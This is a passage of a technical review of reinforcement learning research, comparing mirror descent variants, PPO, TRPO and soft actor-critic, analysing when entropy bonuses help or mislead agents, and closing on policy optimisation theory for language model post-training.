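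The DAPO error floor is high. The part that comes from the actor is

ϑ × (1 + C_ρ) × (ε + √(2ε)) / (1−γ)²,

where ε is the permitted KL error per update divided by η, and C_ρ bounds how much less likely an action can be under the new policy than under the old or the optimal one. With γ = 0.9, C_ρ = 10, ϑ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the floor is about 167, while costs between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 10. Bringing the floor down to about 1.6 requires ε to be one in a million.

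Xiong and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each. DAPO with the KL divergence performed about as well as soft actor-critic, whether it took one gradient step per update or ten. AMPO learned nothing useful on any task, although they say their implementation may not have been the best possible. The comparison supports measuring the actor's error by KL divergence but doesn't test the theorem, because they did not report how close each update came to its target.

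## Experiments on whether deep algorithms behave as the theory says

Neural networks violate most of the assumptions in the proofs, and the bounds give little idea of how much this matters in practice. One way to find out is to make an algorithm follow mirror descent more closely and see whether it learns better. Another is to measure how accurate a working algorithm's gradients and values are, and how far its policy moves in each update.

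### Mirror descent versions of three algorithms

Neumann and colleagues tested the theory's advice directly by building mirror descent versions of soft actor-critic, MPO and Greedy Actor-Critic (which trains its policy to imitate the 10% of actions with the highest critic values). They replaced each algorithm's actor loss with its linear approximation at the current policy, plus a KL penalty weighted by 1/η.

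Neumann and colleagues tried the KL penalty in both directions. KL(π‖πₖ) leads to Hedge, and TRPO uses KL(πₖ‖π). The second is also a form of mirror descent if the variables are the network's scores instead of the action probabilities and the mirror map is the log-sum-exp function. An exact mirror descent step would minimise the new loss completely, but they approximated it with ten gradient steps.

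The easier tasks were the classic control problems of balancing a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm and driving an underpowered car up a hill, each with a continuous-action and a discrete-action version. The harder tasks were three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, from MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used to benchmark continuous control. In the main comparison, the mirror descent agents took ten gradient steps once every ten environment steps, so every algorithm trained its actor for the same number of gradient steps. The classic control results are averages over 50 runs, except for one variant with 30, and the MuJoCo results are averages over 30.

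On classic control, neither the mirror descent versions nor the originals were consistently better. On MuJoCo, Neumann and colleagues ran only soft actor-critic and its variants. The version that penalises KL(π‖πₖ) performed about as well as the original on all three robots. The other version did better than the original on Hopper and worse on HalfCheetah.

The tuned settings explain part of this. On the discrete-action tasks, the best settings for the KL(π‖πₖ) version of soft actor-critic were η = 100 and τ = 0.01. Since ητ = 1, the old policy drops out of the loss, leaving soft actor-critic's own loss. The two algorithms then differ only in when they take their gradient steps, so similar results are to be expected. On the continuous-action tasks, the best settings were η = 100 and τ = 0.001. With η = 100, the penalty hardly restrains the policy, since an exact update would make an action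 about 22,000 times as likely, relative to another, if its Q-value were 0.1 higher. On MuJoCo, Neumann and colleagues fixed η at 10 and tuned only the critic's learning rate and the temperature.

Their soft actor-critic also differs from the usual version in having a fixed temperature and one critic instead of two. It estimates the actor's gradient from the log-probabilities of sampled actions, whereas the usual version passes the gradient from the critic through the action.

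### Three predicted benefits

Similar average performance could hide other advantages, so Neumann and colleagues tested three that the theory suggests.

Policy gradient agents can collapse when the actor's learning rate is only a little too high, and a KL penalty should make this less likely. One experiment tested this on a small task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. Each algorithm trained at least 1,500 agents, with learning rates drawn at random between 10⁻⁹ and 100. An agent succeeded if its average return over 100 episodes, minus three standard errors, reached about 8.86 out of a possible 9.85.

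The mirror descent versions of soft actor-critic succeeded over a wider range of learning rates than the original, and the KL(πₖ‖π) version did best at high ones. A stronger penalty (smaller η) generally helped. With the KL(πₖ‖π) version, 64% of agents succeeded at η = 0.1 and 31% at η = 100. These results are the study's clearest support for the theory. However, even at learning rates that usually worked, some agents failed to reach the threshold within 250,000 steps, most noticeably with mirror descent.

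The mirror descent versions were about as sensitive to the temperature as the originals, over 50 runs per setting on the pendulum and the two-link arm. They might have been less sensitive, since a policy that changes slowly is less likely to collapse onto one action too early. Two of them did moderately better than the originals on the pendulum.

The remaining prediction was that extra actor updates should bring the policy closer to the exact solution when the loss is a mirror descent loss. With an ordinary actor loss, they may just push the policy further towards a critic that is still wrong. Neumann and colleagues tried between 2 and 64 actor steps and a single critic step per environment step, with 60 runs per setting. They found no consistent relationship between the number of actor steps and performance, and mirror descent sometimes did worse with more steps.

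### Whether the agents were really doing mirror descent

Neumann and colleagues first discuss the explanation that ten gradient steps may not have solved the mirror descent problem well. An exact solution depends on η but not on the actor's learning rate. In their experiments the learning rate mattered more than η, which suggests that the network was often far from the solution. A few small gradient steps probably can't move the network far from the old policy anyway, so the penalty has little effect.

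They also kept η constant throughout each run. Adam, the optimiser for the networks, adjusts each parameter's step size during training, and Neumann and colleagues suspect that η needs a similar rule.

Experiments like these measure what mirror descent adds on particular tasks, with particular networks and a particular amount of tuning. They can't show that the theorems are false, because the theorems assume exact or nearly exact updates, and Neumann and colleagues did not measure how close their updates came to the exact ones, which they list as future work. The results do count against a looser idea behind many algorithm designs, that a deep algorithm will improve if its loss looks more like mirror descent.

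Neumann and colleagues did find a large gain when they used a table instead of a network. In this test, an agent starts at the top of a small tree and repeatedly goes left or right. Every move gives a reward of −10 except one, which usually gives −1 but gives −100 about once in 275 visits. That move's average reward is about −1.36, so the best policy always takes it.

Greedy Actor-Critic learned this policy and then lost it. With a critic learning rate of 1/8, the lowest tested, a single reward of −100 can lower the estimate for the good move from −1 to about −13, below the −10 of the alternative. The gradient then favours the alternative, which the policy almost never takes by that point. Because this algorithm's gradient is proportional to one over the probability of the action it favours, it becomes very large and shifts the policy to the alternative. The agent then rarely tries the good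 move again, so it can't correct its estimate.

The mirror descent version reliably learned the best policy on this problem, which is the kind where it should help according to Vieillard and colleagues' averaging argument. However, the approximate version with 250 gradient steps learned faster than the exact closed-form update, so the update's accuracy alone can't explain the gain. An entropy bonus also stopped Greedy Actor-Critic from collapsing. When Neumann and colleagues added noise and partial observability to the classic control tasks, where the agents use networks, mirror descent gave no significant advantage.

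### Gradients and values in PPO and TRPO

The convergence proofs assume accurate advantages, and Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues had earlier measured how accurate these were in standard PPO and TRPO agents (*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, 2018). They compared the agents' gradient estimates with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs. Standard implementations use about 2,000 pairs per update. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

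With 2,000 pairs the similarity was low. It fell as training went on and was lower on harder tasks. Sometimes it was zero or negative, although the agents kept improving. In a network with 10,000 parameters, though, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value, so an estimate with a similarity of 0.1 still contains information about the right direction.

On Walker2D, the value network fitted its training targets closely and generalised well to new data, but its predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. The targets come partly from the network's own earlier predictions, so a network can fit them and still estimate the true values poorly.

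The theorem requires small errors everywhere, but part of a 50% error does no harm in a mirror descent update. If the network overestimates a state's value by 50, the estimated advantage of every action in that state falls by 50, and the update's normalisation removes this shift. When an agent learns from sampled actions, however, the shift adds noise to its gradient. Ilyas and colleagues found much less noise when they replaced the network's predictions with values fitted to five million state-action pairs. Even with the poor predictions, agents earned almost ten times as much reward as agents without a value network.

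They also tested TRPO's central idea that updates which raise the surrogate objective L should also raise the true reward J. Early in training, L and J agreed fairly well. Later, with the usual amount of data, steps that raised L often lowered J. With several orders of magnitude more data, L and J agreed much more closely for TRPO's steps, which suggests that sampling noise was the main cause. This fits the theorem, which assumes exact advantages. PPO's steps often lowered the true reward even with the extra data.

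### Clipping and implementation details

PPO usually earned more reward than TRPO, and many people credited its clipping rule. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the standard PPO code contained nine other changes that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, initialising the network in a particular way and lowering the learning rate over time. They tested both algorithms with and without these changes. The table shows average final rewards, each calculated from at least 80 trained agents.

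| Update | Extra changes | Walker2D | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Best combination found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the extra changes raised PPO's reward by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching between the algorithms made a difference of at most 5%. On every task, PPO with the changes but no clipping beat clipped PPO without them. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two algorithms matters less than these changes. The algorithm mattered most on Humanoid, where TRPO earned 28% more than PPO when both had the changes, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Even there the changes had a larger effect, raising TRPO's reward by 76%. For TRPO, they included a KL limit that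 could vary during training, as a counterpart to PPO's falling learning rate.

Some of these details affect quantities that appear in the theory. In exact mirror descent with an entropy bonus, dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the step size η by ten and multiplying the temperature τ by ten. A programmer who rescales the rewards therefore also changes the effective step size and temperature, perhaps without intending to.

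Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the policies moved on Humanoid. PPO's clipping range should keep the ratio of new to old probability below 1.2, but the largest ratios consistently exceeded that limit. The average KL divergence between successive policies nevertheless stayed below 0.07, the limit they set for TRPO. This is possible because a large ratio for an unlikely action can add little to the KL divergence. For example, if an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratio is 10, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is only about 0.007. The tuned agents were therefore making small updates in KL divergence, the measure that matters for mirror descent.

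This protection can fail during long runs. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) followed PPO agents on Atari games and found that the features their networks computed sometimes collapsed, so the policy could no longer distinguish between states. Around the collapse, the probabilities of some actions fell to a tiny fraction of their previous values, which clipping is meant to prevent. The network also lost its ability to learn, so further training could not repair the policy. This is an extreme case of the problem with shared parameters, because a network that represents all states alike changes its behaviour in all of them whenever it is trained on one.

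### More training for the critic

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about clipping but proposed a different reason for PPO's success. On Hopper, standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch of data, regularly broke its own ratio limit. Single-pass PPO and the plain policy gradient both stayed within the limit, although the plain policy gradient does not impose one, and both earned less reward than standard PPO.

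Wang and colleagues argue that PPO and TRPO do better than the plain policy gradient because they train the value network more. A PPO agent that goes through 2,048 records ten times takes 320 gradient steps with batches of 64, but only 10 if it uses all the records as one batch. With the single large batch, PPO failed on Hopper and its value estimates were far off. TRPO trains its value network in a separate loop, with between 5 and 80 steps per round in four popular software libraries. When Wang and colleagues gave the plain policy gradient more value steps and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on the standard continuous control tasks and was less sensitive to its settings.

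On this account, clipping helps because it slows changes to the policy while the critic catches up. This fits the theory, since the convergence bound for policy mirror descent multiplies errors in the advantages by a very large constant, so a better critic should matter a great deal. The improved plain policy gradient also takes few policy steps per round, so it probably combines small policy changes with accurate values, as the proofs require. The results cast doubt on clipping as an explanation but give no reason to prefer large updates.

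Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why critics need more training than actors. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially at some rate Λ. They estimate that the change in a policy's value is proportional to the size of the parameter change raised to the power (−log γ)/Λ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and Λ = 0.1 per step, the power is about 0.1, so a parameter change a thousand times smaller would only halve the change in value.

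This estimate treats the agent and its environment as a deterministic system. If the policy is stochastic, the performance difference lemma bounds the change in value in proportion to the change in action probabilities. The policy's value therefore varies more smoothly than the estimate suggests, although the bound can be very loose when γ is close to 1.

### Dual averaging with stored advantages

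Some newer methods follow the theory more closely and do report gains. Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026), in *Policy as Data*, avoid having to sum many earlier critic networks by storing past advantage estimates instead. Their algorithm, RDA2C, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. Add the states, actions and advantages to a buffer that holds several recent rounds.
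3. Train a network Z(s,a) to predict the stored advantages. Where the buffer holds several estimates for similar states and actions, the network learns their average.
4. Set the new policy proportional to exp(Z/τₖ), where the temperature τₖ = τ + β/k falls towards τ as the round number k grows, and β is a constant.

This is dual averaging, and the policy is computed directly from Z without a separate actor. For continuous actions, Z is quadratic in the action, which makes the policy Gaussian.

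Peng and colleagues compared RDA2C with a PPO agent that had the same network sizes, learning rate and batch sizes, using ten runs of a million steps for each task. RDA2C achieved higher returns on six of eight MuJoCo tasks, and its average gain was 49.5%. On HalfCheetah, its return was 7,099, compared with 1,864 for PPO. It also did better on eight of twelve Atari games.

The comparison with PPO changes two things at once, because PPO discards its data after every round while RDA2C keeps data from several rounds. When Peng and colleagues gave RDA2C the same kind of critic and stored experience as soft actor-critic, the gain almost disappeared. RDA2C was better on four tasks, tied on one and worse on three. The average difference was +0.6%, with a 95% interval from −2.8% to +4.1%. They caution that intervals from so few runs are too narrow. In a simulation modelled on their data, nominal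 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

The theorem covers finitely many actions. It bounds the average shortfall in reward by a term that shrinks like T^(−1/3) over T rounds, plus a term from the entropy bonus and fitting errors that doesn't vanish as T grows. It also requires the buffer to cover every action in every state the optimal policy visits. The MuJoCo experiments use continuous actions, so the theorem motivates the algorithm there but doesn't guarantee the results.

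### Richer policies

Another possible reason for the weak results is that a Gaussian policy can't represent a mirror descent target with more than one peak, as in the obstacle example. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Neumann and colleagues' negative finding and uses a policy that can represent several peaks. Its network turns random noise into an action in a single pass, then adds Gaussian noise of adjustable size so the algorithm can keep the policy random enough.

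Over 20 runs per task, Wang and colleagues' method earned the highest average reward among 16 algorithms on six of seven MuJoCo tasks and came second on Humanoid. Some of the competing scores come from earlier publications, not from new runs under the same conditions. When the researchers removed the mirror descent term from the loss, performance fell on every task, most clearly on harder ones such as Humanoid.

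However, their mirror descent term only loosely follows exact mirror descent, which would weight the old policy's actions by exp(ηQ). They found such weights unstable with noisy estimates, so their loss weights each action by its advantage when that is positive and by zero otherwise. This trains the network to reproduce good actions sampled from the old policy. Removing the term shows that this kind of imitation helps their policy, but not that an update closer to exact mirror descent would help more. A cleaner test would train Gaussian and multi-peaked policies both with and without the term.

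| Method | Compared with | Runs | Result on MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent soft actor-critic, Neumann and colleagues | Soft actor-critic | 30 | No consistent difference |
| DAPO with KL divergence, Xiong and colleagues | Soft actor-critic | 5 | About equal |
| RDA2C, Peng and colleagues | Soft actor-critic, same critic design | 10 | +0.6% on average |
| RDA2C, Peng and colleagues | PPO, matched settings | 10 | +49.5% on average |
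| Stochastic MeanFlow policy, Wang and colleagues | 15 other algorithms | 20 | Best on 6 of 7 tasks |

A mirror descent method and soft actor-critic usually perform about equally well when they share the same kind of critic and a Gaussian policy. The large gains tend to appear when the data reuse or the type of policy changes too.

Comparisons with PPO also depend on how well the PPO agent performs. Its average score on HalfCheetah is 1,864 in Peng and colleagues' experiments and 4,774 in the MeanFlow comparison. On Humanoid, the scores are 2,370 and 714 respectively. These results don't contradict each other because the settings differ, but percentage gains over PPO can't be compared across papers.

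### Environments that change

Most of these benchmarks have fixed rewards and transitions, the setting where theory gives the least reason to keep the policy close to its predecessor. A no-regret learner should be more useful when the environment changes. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Unified Policy Optimization for Continuous-action Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Tasks and Games* with PORL, whose actor loss is soft actor-critic's plus a penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy.

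On ordinary MuJoCo tasks, PORL did about as well as soft actor-critic or slightly better. In changing environments, adversarial training and two-player games, it learned more steadily and ended with better policies. The regret argument predicts this result, although adding a penalty in this way is equivalent to mirror descent only for a tabular policy.

Qin and colleagues also proved that, in the single-state version of the problem, the last policy converges to the regularised optimum, or to an equilibrium of the regularised game when there are two players. The proof requires an extremely small η, which they found makes the penalty so large that training can become numerically unstable. In their experiments they therefore used a larger η, which the theorem does not cover.

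## Experiments on what the entropy bonus does

An entropy bonus changes which policy is best, but people credit it with making agents explore, smoothing the objective for gradient ascent, and producing policies that cope with changes in the environment. Researchers have found some support for each claim, but also tasks on which the bonus ruins the policy.

### Exploring a grid

In the grid experiment by Neu and colleagues, the agent did not know the transition probabilities. In each of 500 rounds, it took 500 steps with its current policy, updated its estimates of these probabilities and computed a new policy from them. One move in ten failed. Hitting a wall carried a penalty of 0.1, and the agent returned to the start after hitting a wall or reaching a reward. The best policy passes the reward of 50 to reach the reward of 200, and from cells too far from the 200 it hits a wall to return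 to the start.

The algorithm that kept both a uniform reference policy and a fixed temperature was the only one that never found the 200. This is probably because the agent needs more randomness early on, when it must come across the 200, than later, when it must follow a long path precisely. A moving reference policy or a falling temperature allows this change. The algorithms that kept the uniform reference but lowered the temperature in proportion to 1/k, ending at 1/500 of its initial value, found the 200.

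TRPO, which fully evaluates each policy before changing it, tended to converge sooner than a variant that makes one value update per round, but it converged to a locally optimal policy.

This experiment can't separate exploration from optimisation, because an agent that ends up with the 50 may never have seen the 200, or may have seen it but failed to optimise towards it.

### The shape of the objective

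Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, removed the exploration problem by giving the agent the exact gradient. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, where always moving right leads to one reward and always moving down leads to a better one. They trained a tabular softmax policy from random starting points. About 25% of runs ended at the worse reward with ordinary gradient ascent, compared with none when they added an entropy bonus that shrank during training.

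A simpler problem shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent chooses between right and down four times in a row, with the same probability p of choosing down each time. It earns 1 for four rights, 2 for four downs and nothing for any mixture. Its expected reward is (1−p)⁴ + 2p⁴, which is 1 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 1 but only 0.19 at p = 0.5. Gradient ascent from any p below about 0.44 converges to p = 0, the worse solution.

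An entropy bonus with τ = 0.5 adds most at middle values of p, where the policy is most random, and this fills in the valley. The objective then rises from p = 0 to a peak at about 0.98, and lowering τ to zero from that peak takes p to 1. The valley remains with τ = 0.1, while with τ = 5 the objective has a single peak at p ≈ 0.51, where the agent behaves almost randomly.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their grid. They sampled random directions and took a small step from a trained policy both forwards and backwards along each one. The difference between the two changes in reward measures the slope, and their sum measures the curvature. At the worse solution, none of the sampled directions raised the true reward, but many raised the objective that included the bonus. The straight line between the two solutions crossed a valley of poor policies, which disappeared when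 they both made the policy more random and added the bonus. They acknowledge that a better path might go around the valley.

In their MuJoCo tests, they used Gaussian policies whose mean is linear in the state, and fixed the standard deviation at different levels instead of adding a bonus. They used large batches so that the extra randomness would not help merely by reducing noise in the gradient, and judged each policy by its mean action alone. On Hopper and Walker2D, the more random policies reached high rewards sooner, but randomness smoothed the objective only in some environments. Their method, which relies on random directions in parameter space, suits policies with hundreds of parameters but could miss the directions that matter in a large network.

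### Robustness to changed conditions

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved the third claim in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They showed that a policy's expected reward plus its entropy equals the lowest expected reward it can earn when an adversary, having seen the policy, alters the reward function within a budget.

Suppose there are two actions worth 1 and 0, τ = 1, and the adversary can change the rewards r to any r̃ for which exp(r − r̃), averaged over the two actions, is at most 1. A policy's guaranteed reward is then its expected reward plus its entropy minus log 2. If the policy always takes the better action, the adversary can cut that action's reward by almost log 2, or 0.69, leaving about 0.31. If the policy is the Gibbs target, which takes the better action 73% of the time, the adversary's most damaging change makes both actions worth 0.62, and no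 other policy has a higher guarantee.

Their result for altered transition probabilities is weaker. Training with the bonus maximises a lower bound on worst-case performance, but only if the agent trains on a pessimistic reward instead of the true one. The pessimistic reward is the logarithm of the true reward, divided by the episode length, plus the entropy of the next state. Computing it requires knowing how random each transition is, unless every transition is equally random. Eysenbach and Levine say that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

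They also trained agents to push an object to a goal, then added an obstacle after training. The agent trained without the bonus had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the agent trained with it had learned many routes, some of which still worked. The theorem covers a larger set of changes as the policy's entropy grows, and they concluded from both the analysis and the experiments that robustness requires a relatively high temperature.

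### A problem the bonus gets wrong

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) showed in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that an entropy bonus can lead an agent away from a task's only good route when that route is narrow.

In one example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest lead to a bad one. In the good state it picks again, earning 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and losing 20 for any other. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does. The best plan is to go to the good state and then pick a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

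The entropy of a policy spread evenly over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width, which is negative for widths below 1. At τ = 1, the soft value of each state is its achievable reward plus this logarithm.

| State | Reward | Width of the actions that earn it | Entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | −1 | 2 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

The good state gives 2 more reward, but the bad state allows 2.3 more entropy. After discounting by 0.99, going to the good state is worth −0.603 and going to the bad state is worth −0.304.

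The exact Gibbs target would still choose the good state 43% of the time. Soft actor-critic's Gaussian has to settle on one side, and it centred on the actions that lead to the bad state, so almost every episode ended with a loss. PPO, which ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

The failure depends on how large τ is relative to the rewards. In this problem the good state has the higher soft value when τ is below about 0.87, and at τ = 0.2 the Gibbs target gives it a probability above 99.9%. Dividing all the rewards by five while keeping τ = 0.2 would bring the failure back.

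### The general construction

Zhang and colleagues proved that anyone can build such a trap into any MDP with continuous actions. The construction has four steps.

1. Choose a state s, and insert a new state before each state that can follow it.
2. In each new state, let one range of actions lead on to the original next state and another range end the episode.
3. Add a reward for continuing that exactly offsets the extra delay. The best policy without a bonus then always continues, and its value does not change.
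4. Adjust the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending the episode until the new state has whatever soft value is wanted.

The Gibbs target at s depends only on the soft values of the states that follow, so these choices can make it any distribution. If the same construction is used at every state, the policy that is optimal with the bonus earns as little as the worst policy in the original MDP, while the true optimum earns as much as before. More data or better exploration would not help, because the theorem is about the policy a perfect algorithm would find.

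This doesn't contradict the earlier bound on the reward lost to an entropy bonus, because that bound assumes finitely many actions, while continuous ranges of actions can differ in width by any factor. At low temperatures, though, the factor must be enormous. At τ = 0.2, one range must be about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times as wide as the other to make up for a reward that is lower by 10.

Traps are more plausible when there are several action dimensions. Suppose a quadrotor can fly well only if it keeps each of its four rotor speeds within an interval one tenth as wide as the full range. Compared with acting freely, this lowers the policy's entropy by 4 log 10, or about 9.2, at every step. At τ = 0.2, over a horizon of 100 steps, the extra entropy from acting freely adds about 184 to the soft value.

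### Vehicles, quadrotors and walking robots

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six control tasks, with five random seeds each. PPO did better on the three tasks with the most demanding dynamics, which were steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path, and controlling the eight joints of a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic learned well on a simplified quadrotor where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch. When the agent had to set all four rotor speeds, soft actor-critic always failed, while PPO could succeed.

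PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways besides the entropy bonus, so a comparison within soft actor-critic is stronger evidence of what the bonus does. The researchers trained a second critic on the same stored data without the entropy term. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft critic gave high values to actions that took it further off. The plain critic's values had a small peak at steering back and braking, which is what PPO did. For the quadrotor, the soft critic favoured thrust that was too low to stay on the path.

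They then changed the algorithm to use the plain critic in the actor's loss for states where the two critics' estimates differed greatly. The table compares this version with a fixed temperature and with automatic temperature tuning. Returns closer to zero are better on the vehicle and the quadrotor, and higher returns are better on Hopper.

| Version of soft actor-critic | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
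|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed τ = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Automatic τ | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| Plain critic where the two disagree | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

Automatic tuning helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, and it did not outperform PPO on any of the demanding tasks. It sets one temperature for all states, although only some states require precision. Switching critics state by state gave the best average on both tasks. The gain is uncertain on the vehicle, where the standard deviations were 868 for the fixed temperature and 725 for the switching version, and clearer on the quadrotor, where they were 245 and 45. Switching also improved soft Q-learning on the quadrotor, from −6,083 to −4,499.

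Zhang and colleagues present the switching version as a test of their explanation rather than a practical algorithm, because comparing two critics across a whole action space is unrealistic in high dimensions.

They also stress that their analysis does not show that the entropy bonus is unsuitable for control. Soft actor-critic beat PPO on the other three tasks. In one of them, the agent was rewarded for getting closer to a goal behind a wall. PPO's policy moved to the front of the wall and narrowed until it stopped exploring, while the soft critic gave high values to the actions that led around the ends. The entropy term distorted the values in this task, but the distortion helped. An entropy bonus might have helped PPO too, but they did not include one.

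### Separate weights for actor and critic

Where the switching version used its plain critic, it still kept the entropy bonus in the actor's loss. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, studied this split for a version of soft actor-critic with finitely many actions, which had performed poorly on Atari games. They gave the bonus two weights. In the actor's loss, the weight τ keeps the current action random. In the critic's target,

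r + γ × [Q(s′,a′) − ζ log π(a′|s′)],

the weight ζ rewards the agent for reaching states where it will act randomly later. Ordinary soft actor-critic sets ζ = τ.

Their theorem, for the tabular case, again places a no-regret learner in every state. After K updates, the average policy's shortfall in regularised value is at most

(1/(K(1−γ))) × [largest regret in any state + 2 × (sum of the critic's errors)].

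The regret includes the entropy bonus, whose curvature keeps it to order log K if the step size shrinks suitably. Part of the critic's error comes from evaluating each policy only partially, and it fades as the policy settles. The rest comes from the mismatch between the two weights and never fades. The whole bound therefore shrinks roughly like 1/K, down to a floor of

2 × |τ − ζ| × log|A| / (1−γ)³.

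With γ = 0.99, 18 actions, τ = 0.01 and ζ = 0, this floor is about 58,000, while the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 100. The theorem thus gives no reason to remove the critic's entropy. It measures the distance from the policy that is optimal when the bonus counts at every step, so any departure from that policy counts as an error, even one that earns more reward.

Removing the entropy bonus improved scores a great deal. The table shows the average score over the middle half of all runs, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Each game had five runs of 10 million steps.

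| Method | 20 Atari games | 10 hard-exploration games |
|---|---|---|
| Adam LMCDQN, a strong value-based method | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| Soft actor-critic with ζ = 0 and automatic τ | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DQN, a standard value-based method | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| SD-SAC, an earlier repair of soft actor-critic | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| TES-SAC, another earlier repair | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| PPO | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Setting ζ to zero also greatly outperformed the default version on 20 games from other consoles with up to 468 actions. Choosing a small constant ζ separately for each Atari game raised the score only from 0.92 to 0.95, well within the margin of error.

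The critic's entropy term hurt performance when the temperature was tuned automatically. In a test on four games, the algorithm did well with or without the term when Asad and colleagues tuned a fixed τ for each game. With automatic tuning and ζ = τ, the policy became nearly deterministic in the games where the algorithm failed, and slowing the tuning helped. This may be because each change in temperature also shifts the critic's targets, so the actor is always adjusting to values that the tuning has just changed.

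They also removed the entropy bonus from both actor and critic. With one gradient step per actor update, every method scored about zero. With ten steps, soft actor-critic still scored about zero, but methods that anchor each update to the previous policy scored between 0.63 and 1.12. The anchor has no effect on the first gradient step, as in MDPO. On these games, mirror descent could therefore keep the policy random enough to learn without an entropy bonus.

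### Choosing the temperature

The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that worked in one study may not work in another. In the grid experiments, a temperature that started high and fell worked better, but a fixed schedule can't adjust to an unexpected change in the environment. In *Tracking Drift*, Wang and colleagues raised the temperature whenever the critic's largest prediction errors grew, and tested this on four algorithms and 12 tasks. After an abrupt change, soft actor-critic took 14.0% of the training run to regain its earlier performance with the usual automatic tuning, and 7.7% with the new schedule. On MuJoCo tasks, the schedule raised the reward earned over the whole run by 30% when there were abrupt changes and by 24% when nothing changed, so much of the gain came from a better temperature in general and not from reacting to change.

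The studies conflict on whether the critic should include the bonus. Neu and colleagues warned against leaving it out, as A3C does, but the Atari results favour omitting it. Two of the small problems in this report show that either choice can fail. The table gives the expected reward under the exact Gibbs update.

| Problem | Bonus in actor and critic | Bonus in actor only |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target (good state or bad state), τ = 1 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
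| Continue or stop, τ = 5 | almost 100 | 1.7 |

In the continue-or-stop problem, continuing brings both more reward and more entropy, so counting future entropy helps the agent learn to continue. In the narrow-target problem, the state with more entropy has less reward, so counting future entropy can mislead the agent. A low temperature removes both failures, which may be why leaving entropy out of the critic can work well in practice despite the warning.

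The harder conflict is between robustness and precision. Eysenbach and Levine's agent needs a high temperature to keep several routes open, but on the quadrotor the pull towards states with many acceptable actions takes the agent off its path. The two studies therefore imply opposite temperature settings for a quadrotor that must withstand wind, and neither tested a precise task under changed conditions.

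## Evidence from the training of large language models

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to move it towards responses that earn a high reward. The reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its simplest form, the reinforcement learning stage is a one-step problem, or contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. Because a response doesn't affect the next prompt, its Q-value is just its reward, and the powers of 1/(1−γ) in the earlier bounds disappear. The huge number of possible responses makes the problem difficult, but it is manageable because the starting policy, a pretrained base model, already gives some good ones.

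### How the base model enters the bound

The log|A| term in Hedge's regret bound is the largest KL divergence that any competitor can have from a uniform starting policy. For responses of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, log|A| is about 11,500. If the learner starts from a base model instead, the KL divergence from a good policy to that model replaces log|A| in the bound. One good policy is the base model restricted to its correct responses. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, this policy's divergence from it is log(1/p), which is 6.9 when p is 1 in 1,000.

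Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the quality of a base model by C, the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of a best response. After t exact mirror descent updates with step size η, the shortfall in reward is at most (log C)/(ηt). For p = 0.001 and η = 1, this bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 691 updates. Only 12 updates are needed, because each one multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e.

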